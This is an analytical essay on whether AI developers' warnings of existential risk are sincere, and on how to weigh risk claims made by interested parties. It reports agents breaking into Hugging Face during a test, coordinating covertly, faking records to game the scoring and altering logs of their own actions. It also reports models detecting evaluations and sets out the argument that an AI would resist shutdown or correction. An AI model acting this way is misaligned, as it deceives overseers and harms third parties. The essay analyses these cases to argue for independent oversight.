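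On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, citing company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

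So far the companies have paid only legal fees, and the court may well rule that the matter is for legislators to decide. Meta is a defendant even though its leaders have warned of extinction far less than Anthropic's, so keeping quiet offers limited protection. But the plaintiffs' case would be weaker without the companies' own statements. If the plaintiffs win, lawyers at every developer will have good reason to advise executives against warning the public, even about real dangers.

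## Do the people who warn believe what they say?

A warning can win a company customers, investors or a favourable law even if its leaders sincerely believe it. But if they had invented the danger to sell AI, we would expect that they began warning only once they had AI to sell, and that most experts with nothing to sell disagree with them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that neither is true and calls the theory "clearly false". He is mostly right, but the evidence is less clear-cut than he suggests.

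### What the founders said before they had companies

In October 2013, Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, joined a long argument about strategy with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk from AI smarter than people. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript three months later, nearly two years before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was.

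Amodei spent much of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* doubting the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagined an AI that had learned to make people happy by making them smile. Once it was powerful enough, it would fill the world with pictures of smiling faces, which would meet its goal without making anyone happy. Amodei replied that such a crude goal seemed strange for an AI clever enough to make people smile, because it would need a detailed understanding of them. He also suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would fail early because they misunderstood the world.

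Alexander writes that AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This claim is too strong for Amodei, who took the subject seriously in 2013 but was less worried than he is now. It fits Sam Altman and Elon Musk better.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2013 | Discussed AI that could end the world, mostly as a sceptic | Biophysics researcher |
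| Musk, October 2014 | AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, earlier an investor in DeepMind |
| Altman, February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Head of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups |
| Amodei, July 2017 | Feared that companies would neglect safety in a race | Safety researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit |
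| Musk, July 2017 | AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" | Co-chair of OpenAI |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman's statement and Musk's later one as evidence that company leaders understand the danger. The dates make it very unlikely that these men made up the worry to sell chatbots. However, their early fear doesn't rule out ambition at the time, because someone who expects AI to be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to start an AI company.

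An executive who has worried about AI for ten years can still choose to say so when it helps the company most. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale about a week after it closed its $65 billion funding round, while it was also raising usage limits to attract programmers. In 2026 it is hard to tell whether commercial interests or real events explain the timing of warnings, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same summer that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

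Executives' private remarks would be better evidence, since someone who warns of danger to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Jacob Coxon described the opposite in his resignation post, which Axios quotes. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He is only one witness, but Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that concern rises with seniority.

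Colleagues at the same company can have different motives. Alexander cites a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation in which an adviser Amodei had hired told OpenAI's executives how the company might prevent a catastrophic arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

### Researchers outside the companies

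The best-known survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15 percent replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part.

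One version of the main question asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or to leave it powerless in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Both figures cover either outcome, not extinction alone. Other versions of the question had medians of 5 or 10 percent.

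Sixty-eight percent of the respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The low response rate matters if worried people were more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk* shows how large such an effect can be, reporting that people who chose to attend a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of about 50 percent before it started. To check for this bias, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so campaigners can't have produced the result. But this check also weakens the survey as evidence of danger, because people who have hardly thought about a question are unlikely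 to know the answer.

Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is zero, about half of the 2,778 respondents, or some 1,400 researchers, put it at 5 percent or more. That is only about 7 percent of the people invited, but far more than a few executives and their publicity staff.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. It also points to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. AI Impacts replies that it finds funding easily and so has no reason to please funders. But funding may be easy to find partly because funders like the results, so this reply isn't fully reassuring.

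Researchers may also overrate their own field, since it is flattering to work on something powerful enough to end the world. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while forecasters with excellent records put it at 0.38 percent, which offers some support for this explanation. But the institute's forecasters were further off than the experts about AI's success at the mathematical olympiad, so their lower estimate may come partly from knowing less about AI.

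A larger survey seems to contradict the first. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether the public debate represents them. According to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, existential risk was not a leading answer when the team asked researchers what worried them most. AI Impacts, defending its own survey, criticises this one for its 4 percent response rate.

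Both results could be right, because researchers can worry most about other problems and still accept that AI could cause a disaster. Their main worries are a poor guide to how they rate an unlikely disaster, but they show that public talk of extinction gives a distorted picture of what occupies researchers. Concern about the pace of development may have spread since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

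Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in AI, also warn of catastrophe. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company and isn't worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent.

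Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI, so he now has a cause to raise money for. Commercial gain is still a weak explanation for what they say, because both men are warning against the work that made them famous. But they know each other and have read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

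### People who gave up money

Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that only someone who believed the claim behind it would make. A resignation can be one, depending on what the person gives up.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned. But when he refused to sign, Kokotajlo accepted a serious risk of losing the money.

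Coxon's loss is harder to measure. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Axios gives no value for them, and Alexander's estimate that he probably gave up millions is a guess. If the company had promised him $4 million in shares over four years, with the first instalment after six months, he would have earned $500,000 by staying two more months. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for future work, and another employer might have paid him for that time instead.

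He also still owns shares in OpenAI. They might rise in value if customers left Anthropic, but they would fall if governments acted on his warning by slowing the whole industry.

Someone who resigns publicly can gain attention, donors or a new career, and Coxon quickly became one of the most famous people in AI. Forlini complains that Coxon frightened the public without explaining what anyone should do. But Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which he probably would have kept to himself if he mainly wanted attention.

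People who leave are likely to be more worried than those who stay, so their views can't represent the staff. But many who stayed have also spoken up. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal for tools to slow AI development, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the proposed tools would apply to competitors too.

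### The safety movement turns on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition including the Center for AI Safety declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

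The Center for AI Safety was also behind the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. If fear of extinction were a joint campaign to enrich AI companies, it would make no sense for the Center, one of the main campaigners, to attack Anthropic, the company most associated with that fear, just before its share sale. But the Center's accusation that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors supports part of what the cynics say.

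The signatories disagree about the dangers of AI. Nate Soares, who now leads MIRI, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has long dismissed such fears, and Guillaume Verdon wants AI to develop faster. Some also have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes the open-weight models that Amodei's proposed rules could restrict, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and runs another AI company.

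Money also links the safety movement to the developers. Holden Karnofsky, who called the 2013 meeting with MIRI, later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works there.

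A safety organisation can therefore receive more money when Anthropic's value rises, even if it takes none from the company itself. Anthropic's staff may become an even larger source of donations. Such ties could make an organisation hesitate to criticise Anthropic, so criticism is more credible when it comes from an organisation that might have benefited from them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who helped to make it.

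### Why build something you fear?

Many people doubt the warnings because those who issue them keep building AI. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted him in a response under a headline that called this a threat to kill billions of people.

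In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". The reasoning, which Richard Seymour traces to OpenAI's founding, is that careful people should develop powerful AI before anyone worse does. This reasoning is older than either company. In 2013 Yudkowsky, who had no product to sell, said that civilisation wasn't making AI safe and that MIRI's mission was to do it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email made public through a lawsuit, that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first.

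Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company builds superhuman AI first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of being first, the risk falls to

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 percent

But another competitor also leaves everyone less time for testing. If the race raises both risks by half, the total risk is 22.5 percent, and the careful company has made things worse by joining. Joining does harm once the increase exceeds a third. If the careful company has no good plan either, and its risk is 18 percent instead of 10, joining does harm once the increase exceeds about 5 percent.

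Critics have some historical reason to think that the race effect is large. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to counter Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. Each founder could believe they were more careful than the rest, though at most one could be right, and Google ended up with three new competitors.

Being at the front also helps only if the careful company still behaves differently from its rivals when care is expensive. Anthropic told City AM that it has some of the industry's strongest safeguards and a policy on when to slow down (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic could reply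 that a lone pause would only hand the lead to someone worse, but that reply would excuse almost any concession as long as a less careful rival existed.

### How self-interest can bend a sincere belief

Nobody can measure how much one more competitor adds to the danger. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $5 million, and her job would be justified if the added competition raised the risk by a quarter, but not if it raised the risk by half. Her shares give her a reason to favor the lower estimate, and she may sincerely believe it.

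Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. They search harder for reasons to support the conclusion they want, and examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. An engineer who does this isn't lying, because she believes what she says.

Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic, "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He says the staff believe no rival would act as responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

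Self-interest explains the belief that one's own company should build AI better than it explains the belief that AI is dangerous. Someone with shares in Anthropic would be most comfortable believing that AI is safe, since she could then keep the money without worrying. Believing that AI is dangerous makes her work seem heroic, but it also frightens her.

### What a sincere warning is worth as evidence

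Sincerity matters most when people report what they have seen. Coxon said that models now detect when researchers are testing them, and called this "a daily fact" of the work. If he is honest, his account is strong evidence because, unlike outsiders, he worked with the models.

An honest forecast can still be badly wrong. Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon gave no evidence that AI would wipe out humanity and that journalists seldom asked Hubinger and others where their round numbers came from. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch, in the discussion that ifeng summarises, likewise saw no checkable calculation behind Hubinger's "more than 10 percent". Ha did think that Coxon had sacrificed his career for his opinion, which is a good reason to believe that Coxon is sincere but doesn't show that he is right.

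## How should a risk claim be judged when its maker profits from it?

A mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are worn may be right, even though he earns money if she believes him. But his interest affects how much she can learn from his opinion. If he tells every customer to replace the brakes, she learns nothing about her own car from his advice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 10 percent becomes 1 to 9. After a warning,

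new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10 percent. Suppose also that a company would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring publicity. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14 percent.

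| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

If a company would warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, its warnings are not evidence about the danger. Critics who treat a profitable warning as a sign that the danger is unreal need the stronger assumption that the company would warn more often if there were no danger. A developer with a disappointing model might do so to seem powerful, but the critics would have to show that this is happening.

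Nobody can measure these percentages for Anthropic or OpenAI, but the formula is still useful as a reminder to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing anyway. It also shows why counting warnings can mislead. Ten warnings with a ratio of 1.5 would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 87 percent if each speaker had reached a view independently. If the speakers are colleagues who have read the same papers and own the same shares, their ten warnings are closer to one warning as evidence.

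### How money affected research on drugs and tobacco

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest changes published conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely to conclude in the product's favour. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 67 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

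The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference, and company-funded studies did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Companies may test their drugs against weak competitors, or mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The reviewers attribute the difference to bias, though they rate the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies, which is a reason to trust the results more than the conclusions.

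A difference of that size is a reason to discount company research, not to ignore it. Tobacco is a more extreme case. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews of the evidence on other people's smoke. Thirty-nine concluded that it was harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. After adjusting for quality, topic and other differences, the odds of a "harmless" conclusion were about 88 times as high for authors with ties. If an author without ties had a 10 percent chance of reaching that conclusion, a similar author with ties would have a chance of about 91 percent. (The estimate is rough, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 16 to 477.)

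The other ten "harmless" reviews came from authors with no known ties, so people with nothing to gain can also be wrong.

Tobacco companies gained from denying danger. The European Environment Agency reports that from the 1970s they influenced how researchers collected, interpreted and publicised data on second-hand smoke, as they had with smoking itself in the 1950s. AI companies have more mixed interests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks.

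Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) compares the AI and tobacco industries because AI companies do much of the research on their own products' safety and have become more secretive about it. She accepts that the comparison is limited, since some AI leaders emphasise the risks. The lesson from tobacco therefore applies most directly when a developer says a model is safe to release.

### A procedure for judging a claim

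The same five steps work for a warning and for a denial.

1. **State the claim precisely.** Who or what would cause the harm, how bad would it be, by when, and how likely is it? Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing.
2. **Find what the speaker gains and loses if people believe it.** Money is the obvious gain, but status, legal trouble and the approval of colleagues matter too.
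3. **Look for statements against interest and costly signals.** People seldom make a damaging admission unless it is true, so it has a high likelihood ratio.
4. **Seek evidence the speaker doesn't control.** A victim's records or a test that anyone can repeat would count.
5. **Ask what would show the claim to be false.** If no possible event would count against a claim, no event can give it much support either.

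Good evidence at the fourth step can make the speaker's motives irrelevant, as it does for the computer-checked proofs that OpenAI published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes specific claims about the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

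This account embarrasses OpenAI, whose barriers failed, although a swarm of cooperating agents may also impress some investors. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and it needs companies' goodwill to get access in future. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. This admission is also a statement against interest, because it gives critics a reason to doubt the report.

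OpenAI controlled much of the evidence. It set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any information that wasn't already public. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also published its own report on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

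The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. METR could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it, and it found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the records.

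Hugging Face provides a check that OpenAI didn't control. It reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matches the records METR saw. A victim and an attacker usually have opposite reasons to distort the truth, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone. Hugging Face could also have disproved the central claim from its own server logs, for example by finding evidence of a human intruder.

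The report is strong evidence that the agents attacked Hugging Face and cooperated to do it, but it provides little evidence about how often OpenAI's models behave this way, because the agreed terms excluded other incidents and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's power to redact the report could only make the incident look less serious. But METR also warns that its AI assistants may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so the report could also overstate what happened.

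### Cryptographic weaknesses that outsiders can't inspect

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name an algorithm or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

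Both companies gain if people believe their unreleased models can outdo human cryptographers, but they could also lose customers' trust or face tighter government control. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

The companies have also promised to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. The move is costly, but the promise is only a moderately strong signal because they would have had to move eventually.

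The US government provides some outside support. On 2 December three federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed such discoveries. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), makes and breaks codes and has the expertise to check the discoveries. But the companies and officials consulted each other about what to disclose, so their statements are not independent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) also points out that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right if an attack is serious but still slow, or if very few people know how to carry it out.

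Anthropic's earlier findings make the new claim more believable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because it takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the method, and anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, human experts must confirm that it proves the right statement.

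Outsiders could test the December claim in a similar way without learning the method. In many cryptographic systems, each user has a public key and a matching secret key. A university could publish a new public key and challenge the companies to find the secret one. But the challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack were fast enough to complete in practice.

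Until somebody runs such a test, the amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose switching early to the newer encryption would cost a bank an extra $10 million, and an attack on the old encryption would cost it $1 billion. Switching early is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 percent, and a bank could reasonably think it is, given the present evidence. The same evidence would not justify a law that let only Anthropic and OpenAI do this kind of research.

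### An employee's estimate of extinction

Some journalists reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of AI risk less precisely than he gave it. He wrote that "we" at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "above 10 percent" to 10 percent in its headline. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* applied the ten-year period to the company's belief, although Hubinger had applied it only to his own estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) was more careful and called the figure a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

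A high estimate makes Hubinger's work on alignment seem more important and could help his team get more staff and computing power. But according to The Information, his warning might complicate Anthropic's share sale, which an ordinary employee would not want.

His most useful statement was his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. It went against his employer's interest, and he is in a good position to know, because finding such a plan is his job. Anthropic gave investors a related warning in its share-sale documents, writing that models may notice when it is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

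The Straits Times also reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That seems low for a company whose staff fear human extinction, but that week may have been unusual, and some safety research needs little computing power.

None of this supports Hubinger's 10 percent estimate itself. The estimate isn't a count of past cases, and the next ten years will hardly test it, since nobody will be left to compare forecasts if humanity doesn't survive, and survival would barely favor a lower estimate. Suppose a colleague puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent. Hubinger then gives survival a 90 percent chance and the colleague gives it 99 percent. If humanity survives, someone who began undecided between them should lower the chance that Hubinger's view is the better one only from 50 to 48 percent.

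Hubinger could make his view easier to test by forecasting earlier events. For example, he could estimate the chance that by the end of 2028 a model will copy itself to outside computers and keep running against its developer's wishes. If he said 60 percent and his colleague said 20 percent, such an escape would favour his view over his colleague's by three to one. Without forecasts like these, his figure mainly shows how worried one well-informed person is. A listener who started at 2 percent might reasonably raise her estimate a little, but shouldn't just adopt his.

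### The claim that the danger is invented

The long record of early warnings and the views of outside researchers are strong evidence that AI leaders did not make up the danger. A sceptic can still argue that those leaders are mistaken about it.

Sceptics have interests too.

| Who dismisses the danger | What they may gain | What complicates the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Lighter rules, and less of an advantage for competitors known for safety | They may also want customers to think their AI is powerful |
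| Investors opposed to regulation | Lower costs for the companies they own | A serious accident could ruin those companies |
| Short sellers, who profit when share prices fall | Lower prices, if investors decide that AI is weaker than its makers say | Fear of AI could also lower prices by bringing strict rules |
| Writers who sell scepticism | Readers who want to hear that AI is overrated | Writers who sell alarm have the same problem |

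Swoboda and colleagues quote several sceptics with different interests. Nick Clegg dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative while he was Meta's president of global affairs. Aidan Gomez, who criticised the focus on extinction at the British summit in 2023, runs the AI developer Cohere. Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor with no AI model to sell, also thinks the focus is a mistake. But academics can have ties to the industry too. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

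Bayes' rule applies to denials as well as warnings. Suppose a rival's spokesman would dismiss the danger 95 percent of the time if it were not real and 90 percent of the time if it were. His denial lowers a 10 percent estimated probability that the danger is real only to about 9.5 percent. A denial from a researcher who would dismiss the danger 80 percent of the time if it were not real, but only 20 percent of the time if it were, lowers the same estimate to under 3 percent. The most convincing denial would come from someone who lost by making it, such as a safety researcher who gave up a grant because she had decided the problem was not serious.

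Mitchell gives a reason that anyone can examine. She doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the rule against killing. Those who disagree argue that a system can understand a value without having it as a goal. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. It could therefore resist people who tried to correct it, even if it had no wish to harm them.

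In the events at Hugging Face, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, although nobody had asked them to, so it is hard to maintain that AI that hides its behaviour exists only in advertisements. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over the world, and they didn't all behave alike. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points to an agent that recognised the plan as malicious and refused to take part.

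A sceptic should be able to say what evidence would change his mind, just as Hubinger should. He might say it would take an AI that, outside a test, repeatedly prevented its operators from shutting it down. If he would dismiss that as publicity too, no evidence could count against his claim.

### Who should check, and who should pay?

In three of these four cases, the companies held evidence that outsiders lacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need. METR had only part of what is on that list at OpenAI.

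| What METR says investigators need | What it had in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model in the attack |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

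The LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for these limits and wanted investigators to have the same independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American plane crashes. The commenter thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it.

Some state laws are beginning to make risk claims easier to judge. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. From January 2027, New York will require critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If reports cover every large developer, researchers can see whether an incident is part of a pattern.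 METR's terms did not let it study this. Simple counts could mislead, though, because a company that looks hard for problems will report more of them than a careless one.

Hiscott also wants research institutes independent of industry, and a duty to record risky behaviour. She argues that such rules burden companies much less than bans, because they govern how companies develop AI and not what they may sell. They would also produce evidence, which could show that a danger is smaller than people feared.

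An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

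AI developers could pay into a similar fund. A levy of 0.1 percent on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, at the third-quarter 2026 rate, would raise about $108 million a year. That is 270 times the value of the free model use that METR accepted from OpenAI. The government would have to choose the auditors, but it also has a stake in the outcome, because it collects tax from the boom and fears a fall in share prices. An independent board whose members serve fixed terms could reduce the influence of those interests.

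Even well-paid auditors would need access to the companies' models. A law could guarantee them free access, so that a developer couldn't offer it as a favour or withdraw it after a harsh report. It could also bar auditors from taking jobs at companies they had recently judged, which would answer much of Dave Karpf's objection to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.
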